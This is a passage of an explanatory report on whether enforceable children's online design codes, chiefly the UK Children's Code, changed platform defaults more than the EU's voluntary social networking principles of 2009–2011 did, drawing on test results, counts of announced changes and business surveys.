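# Did enforceable children's design codes change platforms more than voluntary principles did?

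## What children's design codes and voluntary principles ask of platforms

A children's design code is a set of legally enforceable rules for designing online services that children are likely to use. The earliest is the UK Children's Code, formally the Age Appropriate Design Code. It applies to social networks, games, apps and many websites, and its 15 standards include private settings and keeping location tracking off until the child turns it on. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote the code and has applied it since 2 September 2021. California passed a similar law in 2022, and Australia must have a code in place by 10 December 2026.

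Earlier efforts relied on voluntary principles, which companies sign or announce but face no legal penalty for breaking. Social networks signed a set in the EU in 2009, and AI companies have since made similar safety pledges. Voluntary principles can include many of the same measures as a code, such as private profiles for minors or an easy way to report abuse, but a company can be penalized for breaking a code. Wood (2024) writes in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* that legislators turned to binding rules because they judged that self-regulation had not worked. Wood was deputy head of the ICO while it developed the UK code, so he is well informed but not detached.

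### Where the UK code came from

In section 123 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, Parliament required the Information Commissioner, who heads the ICO, to prepare a code with standards of "age-appropriate design" for online services "likely to be accessed by children". The Commissioner first had to consult children, parents, child development experts and trade associations. Baroness Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns for children's rights online, introduced the requirement as an amendment to the bill. According to the ICO's *Children's code evaluation* (2023), the amendment came late and with little warning, and staff had 18 months to develop a code from first principles. The UK already had a general law on personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), but Parliament thought companies needed a more specific explanation of how it applied to services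 that children use.

The ICO consulted on a draft in April 2019, and the government laid the final text before Parliament on 11 June 2020. Neither House used its power to block the code within 40 days, and it came into force on 2 September 2020. The ICO then gave companies the full 12-month transition that the Act allowed. Companies that had followed the drafts had even longer to prepare, so a safety feature that appeared in early 2021 may well have been a response to the code, even though the ICO was not yet applying it.

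The UK code covers any service that children under 18 are more likely than not to use, whether or not the company aims it at them. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 protects only children under 13 and applies to websites directed at children. The UK code leaves out counselling services, scheduled broadcasts and websites that only describe an offline business. It applies to companies based abroad if they offer their service to users in the UK.

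### The 15 standards

The standards are design principles, which the ICO's *Standards of age appropriate design* describes as technology-neutral. A company may choose how to meet them, but it must meet every standard relevant to its service. The table groups the standards by what they govern and keeps the numbers from the ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2022), the current text of the code.

| What the standard governs | Standard | What a service must do |
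|---|---|---|
| Company decisions | 1. Best interests | Make the child's best interests a primary consideration in design |
| Company decisions | 2. Impact assessments | Assess and reduce the risks that its use of data poses to children |
| Company decisions | 3. Age appropriate application | Establish users' ages with a certainty that fits the risk, or apply the standards to everyone |
| Company decisions | 6. Policies and community standards | Uphold its own published rules, including age limits |
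| Use of data | 5. Detrimental use | Avoid uses of data with known harm to children's wellbeing |
| Use of data | 8. Data minimisation | Collect only what the feature in use needs |
| Use of data | 9. Data sharing | Disclose no data about children without a compelling reason |
| Settings and screens | 7. Default settings | Start every child on "high privacy" |
| Settings and screens | 10. Geolocation | Start with location options off |
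| Settings and screens | 12. Profiling | Start with profiling options off |
| Settings and screens | 13. Nudge techniques | Refrain from steering children towards less privacy |
| Information and tools | 4. Transparency | Explain its use of data in clear language that suits the child's age |
| Information and tools | 11. Parental controls | Tell the child about any controls, and show an obvious sign when a parent is monitoring |
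| Information and tools | 14. Connected toys and devices | Include tools that let the toy or device meet the code |
| Information and tools | 15. Online tools | Offer prominent ways to exercise data rights and report concerns |

The four standards on settings and screens bear most directly on what a child sees.

**Default settings.** Other users may see a child's personal data only if the child changes a setting to allow it. The company itself may use the data only to run the service, unless the child individually turns on each optional use, including personalisation. Software updates must preserve the child's choices, and any new setting must start at high privacy. The ICO reasons that many children never change their settings, so the defaults have to protect them. A company may depart from the rule if it can demonstrate a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests.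 It also need not offer a setting for data without which it could not provide its "core" service at all. A company could stretch that term to cover almost any feature, and the ICO warns that it will look very carefully at such claims.

Geolocation options must be off by default unless there is a compelling reason for them to be on. The child must see an obvious sign whenever tracking is active, and any option that shows the child's location to other people must turn off at the end of each session. A map may use a child's location to give directions, since it could not work otherwise, but it may not keep tracking after the child closes it. The ICO is concerned about children's physical safety, including the risk of abduction and sexual abuse.

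**Profiling** is the automated use of personal data to infer or predict things about a person, such as what will hold their attention. Recommendation feeds and targeted advertising commonly rely on it. Options that use profiling must be off by default unless the company has a compelling reason, and the company may allow profiling only if it protects the child from harmful effects, in particular a stream of content that damages their health or wellbeing. In the ICO's example of a music download service, a child should be able to search for tracks without getting recommendations based on past listening, because the two are separate elements of the service. Wood explains that the code covers the use of children's data to target harmful content at them, but not harmful content as such.

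**Nudges.** A nudge is a design feature that steers users towards the choice the company prefers, such as a large bright "accept" button beside a faint "no thanks". Services may not use nudges to lead children to give unnecessary data or weaken their privacy protections. Unlike the other three standards, this one has no exception for a compelling reason. It concerns only data and privacy settings, so it doesn't cover every technique for keeping a child on an app.

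### How the UK code binds

The ICO cannot fine a company simply for departing from the code. Under section 127 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, a failure to follow it "does not of itself" make anyone liable to legal proceedings. But the same section requires the ICO, courts and tribunals to take the code into account wherever it is relevant to a decision under data protection law. For serious breaches of that law, the ICO can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

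Suppose a social network shows the location of its 14-year-old users to strangers unless they turn the feature off. The ICO could fine the company only if it found a breach of the GDPR, such as a failure to process data fairly or to build in data protection by default. It would give heavy weight to the code's geolocation standard, and the company would have to explain why its users' best interests justified a different default. Some of the code's other standards match duties in the GDPR itself, such as minimising data and carrying out impact assessments, so a company that neglects them may be breaking the law whatever the code provides.

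The pressure this puts on a company depends a good deal on the regulator. The ICO says it will give more time to companies with a well-documented case for their approach, and be more ready to act against those that ignore clear evidence that children use their service and face serious risk. Parliament has since strengthened the law behind the code. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 adds "children's higher protection matters" to the GDPR's rule on data protection by design, as the law firm Kennedys explains in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*. The code itself is still not binding legislation.

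### From pledges to statutes

The word "code" in a title doesn't reliably indicate legal force. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children's privacy code* (2026), published on 20 October, covers much of the same ground as the UK's code, including high-privacy defaults, limits on profiling and a ban on deceptive design. But it is guidance, and its weight comes from the privacy law it interprets. It therefore has more legal force than voluntary principles, which have no law behind them, but less than the UK code, which is statutory. Parliament required the UK code and had the chance to veto it, and neither the regulator nor the courts may disregard it.

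Australia is going further. Its Privacy Act, as amended in December 2024, requires the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) to register a children's code, and breaking that code will itself be a breach of the Act, with civil penalties. *OAIC's Children's Online Privacy Code* (Read, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) puts the penalties at up to A$3.3 million, and higher for serious interferences with privacy. At the beginning of December 2026 the code had not yet been registered, according to the OAIC's *Children's Online Privacy Code* page, which gave 10 December as the deadline. The public draft, *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (OAIC, 2026), would by default limit companies to the data strictly necessary for their service. It would require a parent's consent for most optional uses of data about children under 15, and no consent could last longer than 12 months.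 The draft left the starting date blank, and in April the OAIC had yet to confirm one, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Australia exposure draft of Children's Online Privacy Code signals tougher standards* (2026). There is therefore no evidence yet from Australia of what such a code achieves.

The most binding measures are statutes that impose design duties directly and carry their own penalties. One is the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which draws heavily on the UK code but which the state's Attorney General enforces as law in its own right. Another is the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023, under which the communications regulator Ofcom can fine companies that fail to protect children from harmful content. On 25 November 2026, Australia's Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act, which is separate from the privacy code. *Australia passes tough legislation requiring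 big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Act provides for annual risk assessments and opens the way to fines in the billions of dollars.

The scale ranks rules by their formal force. California's code ranks two steps above the UK's, but litigation has kept most of it from taking effect, while the UK code has applied without interruption since 2021.

### Four kinds of change, and three questions about them

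Wood sorted the safety and privacy changes that large platforms announced into four kinds, and later counts in this report use his categories:

- A *default protection* is on from the start, so that neither child nor parent has to act. Private accounts for all new teenage users are an example.
- An *end-user tool* works only if a child or parent finds it and switches it on, as with most parental controls.
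- *Information* explains something, such as a privacy notice in plain language or a guide for parents.
- *Support* gives help to a child in difficulty, for instance by pointing them to a helpline.

The categories describe the form of a change and not its strength, so a count gives minor and major defaults the same weight. The difference between defaults and tools still matters a great deal, because Wood found evidence that few families use parental controls and that the controls do not work especially well. The UK code does not require companies to offer parental controls and only sets conditions for those that do. A platform that responds mainly with a parental dashboard is therefore doing something the code permits, but it may not be meeting the code's central demand for protective defaults.

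Counting changes also shows only whether the design changed. Different evidence is needed to show whether the rule caused the change and whether the change made children safer. The ICO drew a similar distinction in its evaluation, which moved from outputs to outcomes to impact and treated impact as the hardest to measure.

Suppose a social network makes teenage accounts private in the spring of 2021. Anyone can check the design by opening an account with a teenager's date of birth. Attributing the change to the UK code is harder, because the company was also answering to the GDPR, American children's privacy law and bad publicity, and might have acted anyway. Timing is limited evidence because, as Wood points out, companies often move before a law takes effect, sometimes to show that they can regulate themselves and sometimes to set the norm early. The best evidence comes from comparing what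 the company did under the rule with what it did in countries without the rule, or on matters the rule did not cover.

Safety is even harder to establish because it depends on what children do after the design changes. A private account protects a 13-year-old from strangers only if the platform knows the user is 13, and a child who signs up as an adult gets an adult's settings. The ICO's research found that half of parents had helped their children get around age restrictions.

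## The EU's voluntary principles for social networks, 2009 to 2011

The Safer Social Networking Principles are the best-measured case of companies voluntarily promising to protect children online. The European Commission brokered the agreement, and 17 companies signed it on 10 February 2009. Testers working for the Commission opened accounts as children on the companies' sites in three rounds between October 2009 and June 2011. Among other things, they checked whether profiles were private by default, a setting that the UK code later required and several platforms introduced in 2021.

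### What the companies signed

The agreement grew out of a task force that the Commission set up in April 2008 with social networks, researchers and child welfare organisations. That July the Commission also asked the public about age verification, content ratings and social networking (European Commission, *Public Consultation on Online Social Networking*, 2008). The companies wrote the principles themselves, in consultation with the task force. Facebook, MySpace, Bebo, Google (for YouTube), Microsoft and Yahoo! signed, as did networks that were large in one country, such as Hyves in the Netherlands and Nasza-klasa in Poland. There were 20 signatories by June 2009 and later 21.

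Two social scientists, Elisabeth Staksrud of the University of Oslo and Bojana Lobe of the University of Ljubljana, ran the first round of tests. The table gives the seven principles and the verdicts they published on 22 services in *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking Principles* (Staksrud and Lobe, 2010). They did not test principles 5 and 7, mainly because doing so would have meant reporting illegal material.

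| Principle | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of safety among children, parents and teachers | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 2. Make services appropriate to the age of their audience | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| 3. Empower users through tools and technology | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 4. Provide easy ways to report abuse | 7 | 15 | 0 |
| 5. Respond to notices of illegal content or conduct | Not tested | | |
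| 6. Encourage a safe approach to personal information | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| 7. Assess ways of reviewing prohibited content | Not tested | | |

The European Commission's announcement, *Redes sociales* (2009), listed making the profiles and contact lists of all under-18s private by default among the measures the companies would take. The wording of the agreement itself is much weaker. Under principle 3, the measures "may include for example" eight things, one of which is private profiles, and each company was to decide which of them suited its service. A network could therefore leave a 14-year-old's profile open to strangers and still fairly say that it was keeping to the principles.

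Each company also had to write a "self-declaration" describing what it was doing under each principle. All 20 except the Italian site Giovani did so between April and June 2009.

### The first tests

A team of 13 national experts tested 25 services in October and November 2009, each in its main language. They first compared each company's declaration with the principles, then compared the service with the declaration. For the second comparison, they registered as an 11-year-old girl, a 15-year-old girl and an adult, and noted what each could see and do. They used the adult account to search for the child's profile. From the child's account, they asked the company for help in a message saying "someone is sending me scary messages".

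Fourteen services had declared that profiles of under-18s were private by default, and the testers found this to be true of seven. Five of the others showed some of the child's information to other users, and two had no particular restrictions. Six more services had private defaults without having declared them, for a total of 13. But only 10 of the 25 services hid all of the child's personal information from everyone except friends. That is exactly 40%, which is probably the figure the Commission announced in February 2010. Some news coverage, including Out-Law's *Social networking sites failing to hide kids' details, finds European Commission*, gave the base as 22 sites, but 40% of 22 is not a whole number. Some of the other results do have bases of 22 or 23, because some tests did not apply to some sites.

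Principle 3 got the best marks in the table even though half the claims about private defaults were false, because the marks cover everything that came under the principle, including blocking other users and deleting comments. They measure whether a company did what it had declared, so a company that declared little could score well by doing little. The marks are therefore a fair guide to whether companies described their services honestly, but a poor guide to how well the services protected children.

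The results on age checks and reporting were also weak. Seven services that had turned the 11-year-old away accepted her when she gave a different date of birth, and every tester eventually registered as an older user on the same computer. Of the 22 services that received the request for help, 13 did not answer during the test period and seven answered within 24 hours. Services did much better at providing safety information. Out-Law reports that 19 of 23 sites had some aimed at children, though it was easy to find and understand on only 14.

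Staksrud and Lobe acknowledged the limits of their tests. The testers were adults posing as children, the companies offered very different services, and each service was tested at only one point in time. Staksrud and Lobe let the companies comment on drafts before publication.

### The 2011 tests

The Commission split the second assessment in two. For the first part, testers examined 14 sites, mostly conventional social networks, in December 2010 and January 2011. The European Commission's June 2011 press release, *only two social networking sites protect privacy of minors' profiles by default*, reported that only Bebo and MySpace restricted minors' profiles to approved contacts by default. Four sites allowed only approved contacts to contact a minor by default. On the other ten, friends of friends or strangers could send messages or comment.

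The remaining nine services were a blogging platform, a gaming network, photo and video sites, virtual worlds and two general portals. Testers examined them between March and June 2011, and in September the European Commission (2011) announced that two of the nine, Habbo Hotel and Xbox Live, had friends-only defaults. Digital Media Wire reported that the other seven showed a considerable amount of personal information to people outside the child's contacts, which could help a stranger identify the child. On some services, a person with no account could reach a child's profile through a video or picture the child had posted.

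The sites did much better on other measures. In the first group, 13 of the 14 sites had safety information aimed at minors (all but the Danish site Arto), as did eight of the nine in the second group. Ten sites in the first group and seven in the second answered a request for help.

The headline results of 40%, 14% and 22% do not form a trend. The June and September results cover different sites, so the rise from 14% to 22% does not show a change over time. Together they give 4 of 23 services, a sample closer to that of 2009, though the mix of services had still changed a little. The best comparison uses only the 14 sites in the June results, because testers had examined all of them in 2009 and nearly all had signed up at the start.

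| The same 14 sites | Autumn 2009 | Winter 2010–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a child's request for help | 5 | 10 |
| Kept minors' profiles out of external search engines | 6 | 12 |
| Showed minors' information or profiles only to approved contacts by default | 6 | 2 |

The Commission published the first two comparisons. The third matches the ten services that Staksrud and Lobe named as friends-only against the sites in the later round. MySpace passed in both rounds, and Bebo passed only in the second. Facebook, Giovani, Tuenti, the Lithuanian site One and the German school network SchülerVZ passed in 2009 and failed a little over a year later.

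This does not establish that five networks loosened their settings, because the second test may have been harder. The 2009 testers checked whether only friends could see a child's personal information, while the later ones checked whether only friends could see the whole profile. Even so, private defaults were the measure the Commission had publicised most, and there is no sign that they became more common, while the other two measures doubled. A likely reason is that social networks grow when users find one another, and friends-only profiles make that harder. Answering messages and hiding profiles from Google do a network little harm.

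The tests also cannot show that the principles caused the improvements, because nobody tested the sites before February 2009 or tested comparable networks that had not signed. Some companies were under other pressure too, as MySpace and Facebook had both reached agreements on child safety with the attorneys general of 49 American states. The repeated public testing, which most voluntary schemes lack, may have contributed as much to the improvements as the signatures did.

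### What a pass was worth

A simple count can leave out much of what the site-by-site reports found. Arto, a small network with about 90,000 profiles, was open to children from the age of 10. It had declared that its profiles were not private by default but showed only a child's name, age and area. Donoso (2011) reports in *Results of the Assessment of the Implementation of the Safer Social Networking* that anyone, even without an account, could see much more, including a child's school, pictures, political views and relationship status. Choosing the "private" setting did not hide these details from other registered users.

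To test how Arto handled reports of abuse, the tester had two invented children bully a third with a nasty comment and a hurtful picture, then reported it from the victim's account. Arto replied within an hour and a half and deleted one bully's profile, but that bully could register again with the same email address. Nothing happened to the other bully, and the filter that Arto advised the victim to use was not working. Arto would still count as a success if sites were judged only on whether they reply to children.

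*Risky Social Networking Practices Among "Underage" Users* (Livingstone, Ólafsson and Staksrud, 2013) used interviews from spring and summer 2010 with 25,142 internet users aged 9 to 16 in 25 European countries. Of those aged 9 to 12, 38% had their own profile on a social network, even though Facebook, by far the most popular, required users to be 13. Most of these children must have been on a site that had no age limit or did not have their real age. A default setting for under-18s would still have covered a 10-year-old who claimed to be 13.

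### Two readings of the results

The Commission became steadily less patient. In February 2010 Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, welcomed the progress but said that she expected all companies to do more and that minors' profiles needed to be private by default. The Greens in the European Parliament wanted legislation if companies would not act voluntarily, according to Greens/EFA's *child safety on social networking sites*. By April 2011 Reding's successor, Neelie Kroes, was calling on every network to immediately make minors' profiles private by default, Out-Law reported. In June she said she was "disappointed" and would press for a clear commitment in a revised agreement. The Commission had said in 2009 that the companies were already promising essentially this.

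A writer on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes government regulation of the internet, thought Kroes had misread her own results. Within two years, on sites that were still quite new, safety information had become clearer, reporting worked better and terms of use were easier for children to follow. The writer thought the only remaining dispute was over who should choose the default settings, and argued that strict defaults would make it hard for teenagers to meet people, which is the point of a social network. A child or parent who disliked the openness could change the setting. The writer also doubted that the scheme was self-regulation, since the Commission was steering it.

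There seems to have been real progress, which a verdict based only on private profiles would miss. The argument about defaults is weaker, because it relies on children being able to change the settings. The Commission pointed out that in the same European survey, 56% of 11- and 12-year-olds said they knew how to change the settings on their profile, against 78% of 15- and 16-year-olds. That leaves a large share of the youngest users with whatever the company chose. The worry about meeting people applies more to a 17-year-old than to a 12-year-old, but the principles did not distinguish between them.

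Livingstone and colleagues use a definition of co-regulation that requires a legal link between the scheme and the state. The 2009 principles had no such link, so they were voluntary by that definition, and the Commission could only test, criticise and hint at legislation.

### What followed

Before turning to binding rules, the European Commission extended its voluntary approach to more companies. In February 2011 it invited device makers, internet providers and app companies to join the social networks in a new platform, and that December it launched a coalition of chief executives whose agenda included age-appropriate privacy settings. In 2012 it published a general strategy on a better internet for children.

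A decade later, the EU passed a binding law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires online platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on how to comply recommend private accounts by default. The EU now asks for roughly what it announced in 2009, but it can fine platforms that break the law.

### Codes for the people who build software

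The companies in the EU scheme knew what the Commission wanted and mostly did not do it. Codes might still influence individuals, by reminding the people who design and build products of their obligations. Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). The code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, sets out duties such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy.

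Researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios, each involving an ethical decision at work. They told one group to consider the ACM code and compared its answers with those of a control group. The instruction had no observed effect. The design followed an earlier study in behavioural ethics.

Unlike the EU tests, this was a controlled experiment, but it addresses a narrower question. Its 168 participants read a code that somebody else had written and answered questions about imaginary cases. They had not publicly signed the code, and nobody was going to check whether they followed it. The experiment could also have missed a small effect because of its sample size. Still, it counts against the hope that a well-written code will change products simply because developers have read it.

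The Dutch Code for Children's Rights, from 2021, is a more recent set of ten principles for designers and developers on building digital services with children's interests in mind. Leiden University and the Amsterdam research institute Waag wrote it for the Dutch interior ministry. The code is not legally binding, although it draws on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child and the GDPR, which are. It is not yet clear whether it has changed any product.

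## What platforms changed when the UK Children's Code took effect

Large platforms announced more protections for children in 2021, the year the ICO began to apply the UK code, than in the previous four years combined. Several made teenagers' accounts or uploads private by default, which most networks had not done under the EU's voluntary principles. The Commission's evidence came from opening accounts as children, whereas researchers studying the UK code mostly counted what companies announced, and the ICO asked businesses what they had done.

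### Two counts of announced changes

Wood searched the websites of Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, which he chose because so many children use their services. He logged 128 changes between 2017 and early 2024, with 32 in the first four years, 42 in 2021 and 54 after that. The table breaks them down using the list in his annex.

| Company | Default protections | End-user tools | Information | Support | Total | Of which in 2021 |
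|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26 | 17 | 12 | 6 | 61 | 16 |
| TikTok | 16 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 31 | 15 |
| Google | 17 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Snap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| All four | 63 | 37 | 21 | 7 | 128 | 42 |

Announcements peaked in 2021, and the mix shifted from tools toward defaults. The companies announced 14 tools and 12 defaults from 2017 to 2020, then five tools and 25 defaults in 2021. They announced 26 more defaults by early 2024. Snap announced almost no changes in 2021 and most of its changes in 2023.

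The size of the 2021 peak depends partly on how many changes one counts in a single announcement. One TikTok post of 13 January 2021 accounts for seven of that year's 25 defaults. Two of the seven, a ban on direct messages for under-16s and a ban on virtual gifts for under-18s, were not new. In the Canadian version of the post, TikTok's Tracy Elizabeth listed both as earlier updates, and Wood also logs them under 2020 and 2019. Without the repeats, 2021 has 40 changes and 23 defaults, still far above any earlier year. The January date is a bigger problem for Wood's statement that 21 of the 25 defaults came in the summer or early autumn, just before the ICO began to apply the code. Seven of the 25 on his own list came in January, so no more than 18 can have come in those months.

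Wood's "default" category also covers more than settings, including permanent design features and some changes to content rules, such as a revision of TikTok's moderation policy. But the list is certainly incomplete. Wood wrote to 50 companies asking what they had changed and why. Eight replied, none with a detailed breakdown by law, and his team heard of major changes that companies had never publicised. The 5Rights Foundation, the campaign group chaired by Baroness Kidron, helps fund the research centre that published his work, so the sponsor had an interest in showing that the code worked. The list links to each announcement, though, so anyone can check it.

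Mootz and Blocker's *UK Age-Appropriate Design Code Impact Assessment*, published by the research institute Children and Screens, reports a lower count of 91 changes between May 2018 and September 2023. Five researchers read the press releases for YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat, Instagram, Amazon's marketplace and Google Search, and one reviewer checked every entry for consistency. The count includes only changes that affected minors, applied in the UK and brought the service closer to the code.

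Most of the gap between 128 and 91 comes from what each count included. Wood covered everything the four companies ran, including Facebook, Meta's virtual reality products and Google's chatbot Bard, over a longer period. He also included changes that did not apply in the UK, such as TikTok's 2023 limit on personalised advertising to teenagers in the EU. Mootz and Blocker added Amazon but left out Facebook. The two counts draw largely on the same announcements, so they do not independently confirm each other.

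Mootz and Blocker counted 44 changes under safety and wellbeing, 43 under age-appropriate design, 31 under privacy and data, and 11 under time management, with many changes counted under more than one subject. These figures don't show whether most changes were to defaults or tools. On one page of their report, they describe nearly 100 changes as made "because of" the code, which goes further than their evidence. At least seven of the 91 came before the ICO published its first draft in April 2019, among them a way to report spam in Google's search results. In their discussion, however, they accept that they cannot tie changes to the code with certainty.

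Before the code, platforms mostly reserved extra safeguards for children under 13. By 2023, many had extended them to 16- or 17-year-olds.

### The main changes of 2021

**TikTok** moved first, making all registered accounts of users under 16 private on 13 January 2021, so that only followers they approved could see their videos. Its European head of privacy, Elaine Fox, announced the change in *Strengthening privacy and safety for youth on TikTok* (2021). TikTok also limited comments on these users' videos to friends or nobody, prevented downloads and stopped suggesting their accounts to other people.

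TikTok gave users aged 16 and 17 less protection than younger users. A chart that TikTok (2021) published with the changes shows that their accounts were still public by default, that downloads of their videos were off by default, and that only friends could reuse the videos in Duet and Stitch, two features for making a new video from someone else's. In August TikTok tightened the settings again. New users aged 16 and 17 now had direct messages set to "no one" by default. TikTok also stopped sending notifications after 9 p.m. to users aged 13 to 15 and after 10 p.m. to those aged 16 and 17. Bloomberg Government's *Social Platforms Feel Policy Pressure on Teen Privacy Controls* (2021) reports that several platforms were tightening their settings around the same time.

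Instagram followed in July. New users under 16, or under 18 in certain countries, would start with a private account, according to iMore's *Instagram is making major changes for young people on its platform*. Instagram had previously asked new users to choose between public and private. In tests, eight in ten young people accepted the private default. Facebook called private accounts the right choice for young people in *Giving Young People a Safer, More Private Experience on Instagram* (2021), but wanted to leave room for young creators trying to build a following.

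Instagram's new default did not apply to teenagers who already had public accounts. They kept those accounts and received only a notification about the private option, whereas TikTok had switched existing accounts. For more than three months after the ICO began to apply the code, a 14-year-old who signed up in a browser did not get the new default either. On 10 December, the company added a note to Instagram's *Giving young people a safer more private experience* (2021) saying that the change would reach the web version and the smaller IG Lite app over the next several weeks.

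**YouTube** made uploads private by default for users aged 13 to 17 in August. Teenagers could still make a video public, but YouTube reminded them who would be able to see it. It also turned autoplay off by default for teenagers and turned on reminders to take a break and go to bed (Google, *New safety and digital wellbeing options for younger people on YouTube*, 2021).

Google announced changes to its other products at the same time, in a post by Mindy Brooks (2021), *Giving kids and teens a safer experience online*. One was to **location history**, a feature that records where a user has been. Silicon Republic's *Google and YouTube add to child privacy and protection features* points out that it was already off by default for everybody. The change was that under-18s could no longer turn it on, and TRT World (2021) reported that this would apply worldwide. Google's earlier setting already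 fitted the code's rule that location options start off, and the new one went further.

Google and Meta both changed their ad targeting for under-18s. Google said it would block ads targeted at them by age, gender or interests (Gurman, 2021, *Google limits ad targeting for users under 18*). Meta had just stopped advertisers on Instagram, Facebook and Messenger from targeting teenagers by interests, but still allowed targeting by age, gender and location. It removed the gender option in 2023.

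| Change | Announced | Ages | Closest standard in the UK code |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok: accounts private | January 2021 | 13–15 | 7. Default settings |
| TikTok: accounts not suggested to other users | January 2021 | 13–15 | 7. Default settings |
| Instagram: new accounts private | July 2021 | Under 16, or under 18 in some countries | 7. Default settings |
| Instagram, Facebook and Messenger: ads targeted only by age, gender and location | July 2021 | Under 18, or older in some countries | 12. Profiling |
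| YouTube: uploads private | August 2021 | 13–17 | 7. Default settings |
| YouTube: autoplay off, break and bedtime reminders on | August 2021 | 13–17 | 13. Nudge techniques, which encourages prompts that support wellbeing |
| Google: location history unavailable | August 2021 | Under 18 | 10. Geolocation |
| Google: no ad targeting by age, gender or interests | August 2021 | Under 18 | 12. Profiling |
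| TikTok: direct messages set to "no one" | August 2021 | New users aged 16–17 | 7. Default settings |

These changes reached well beyond the UK. TikTok published European, American and Canadian versions of its January defaults, Google announced the YouTube defaults on its Canadian blog, and Instagram's private-account setting applied everywhere, with an age limit that varied by country.

The changes matched the code closely but not completely. The default settings standard protects everyone under 18, but TikTok made accounts private by default only for under-16s. The profiling standard covers recommendation feeds as well as advertising, yet Wood's list for 2021 includes no change that turned off personalised feeds by default for children. By early 2024 all four companies offered a feed without profiling, but only as an option, after the EU's Digital Services Act required one. The companies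 limited what advertisers could do with children's data sooner than they limited their own recommendations. This may be because the feed keeps people on the service, and companies can argue under the code that they have a compelling reason to profile.

### Private profiles in 2011 and 2021

Default private profiles offer the best comparison with the voluntary principles. In the Commission's 2011 results, four of 23 services showed a minor's profile only to approved contacts by default. In 2021, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube introduced some version of this default within eight months. Mootz and Blocker list these three and Snapchat as the four most popular social media platforms among young people in the UK and the US. Facebook, which had failed the 2011 test, moved new users under 16 (under 18 in some countries) to more private settings in 2022. Wood recorded no equivalent change at Snap,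 which may mean only that Snap saw no need for one.

The comparison is seriously limited because the evidence for 2021 is the companies' own claims, and the EU's testers had found half of such claims false in 2009. The services also differ, since the Commission never tested TikTok or Instagram.

Some of the 2021 defaults would fail the 2011 test, which covered the whole profile. YouTube's would fail because it covers only uploaded videos. TikTok's would fail for a 17-year-old, and Instagram's for a 15-year-old who had joined with a public account before July 2021.

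Even so, the difference looks too large for these problems alone to explain. If the companies did what they announced, a 15-year-old who joined TikTok or Instagram in 2022 with her real date of birth started with an account closed to strangers. In the 2011 results, 19 of the 23 services did not start 15-year-olds with such an account.

### Games and smaller platforms

Wood found similar changes outside the four giants, though he did not count them systematically. Pinterest made accounts private by default in 2023, including those of 16- and 17-year-olds, whom TikTok's 2021 default had left out. It also removed the existing followers of users under 16 so they could choose again whom to accept. Yubo, a social app, requires every new user to pass an age estimation check, a stricter rule than any of the four giants had announced.

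In 2022 Epic, the maker of *Fortnite*, set strict defaults for players under 18. Nobody could chat with them, their profile details were hidden, only invited players could join their parties, and personalised recommendations were off. Children under 13 could start playing before a parent gave consent, with voice chat and purchases switched off. These settings closely resemble those in the UK code, but Epic was also settling a case with the US Federal Trade Commission, which objected to voice and text chat being on by default for children. In 2023 Roblox barred advertising from any game open to under-13s, which was more than the law required. Several other changes in the games sector were tools or information, such as the settings PlayStation added in 2021 for controlling who could interact with a player.

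Poki, a free games website with more than 60 million users, is the clearest case of a small service changing in response to the code. 5Rights approached the company with evidence that it was tracking children by default, sharing their data with third parties and steering them towards weaker privacy. After eight months of discussion, Poki set its defaults to high privacy, stopped tracking precise locations and based advertising on the page being viewed instead of on user profiles. It made these changes for all its UK users, including adults, but not in other countries. The account comes from 5Rights, but it is hard to explain why Poki would make the changes only in the UK if not because of the code.

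### What ordinary businesses reported

Most companies that the code covers are much smaller than these and never announce a design change. To learn about them, the ICO commissioned surveys in early 2021, autumn 2021 and autumn 2022. IFF Research's *An Industry Perspective on the Children's code (Wave 3)* (2023) covers the last of these, a survey of 407 businesses that earned money from online services children might use. No list exists of the firms the code applies to, so the sample may not represent them, and all the data are self-reported. The ICO used all three surveys in its 2023 evaluation. The team that wrote it had not worked on the code, but the regulator was still assessing its own policy.

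About three-quarters of firms had heard of the code in every survey, but the share that said they understood it in detail fell from 22% in early 2021 to 14% in late 2022. IFF Research also gave firms that knew of the code seven statements about it, two of them true. Two of the 336 firms picked out both true statements and no false ones.

The share of firms that said they fully conformed barely changed between 2021 and 2022. It was 44% in one year and 46% in the other, but IFF Research's summary and main text differ on which year had which figure. In 2022 about half of firms thought they still had changes to make. The conformance figures are difficult to trust because firms that could not say what the code contained were judging whether they met it. Some interviewees simply assumed that they did, and one tutor relied on his franchise's head office to deal with the rules.

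The limited outside evidence suggests lower conformance. In its work on age assurance, the ICO found that online services were not adequately assessing or addressing the risks to children's data. By February 2023, only five organisations had obtained certificates under the two children's privacy schemes the ICO had approved. The finding on risks is the stronger evidence, because certification is voluntary and most firms that met the code would have had no need to apply.

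The share of firms reporting recent changes to how they used children's data rose from 37% in early 2021 to 41% that autumn, then fell to 27% a year later. Some had finished the work, while others felt no urgency. IFF Research asked the roughly 111 firms in the 2022 group whether they had made each type of change because of the code or would have made it regardless.

| Type of change | Because of the code | Regardless of the code |
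|---|---|---|
| Ways of estimating users' ages | 47% | 45% |
| Privacy information, community standards and policies | 45% | 46% |
| Reviewing risks to children from the use of their data | 44% | 51% |
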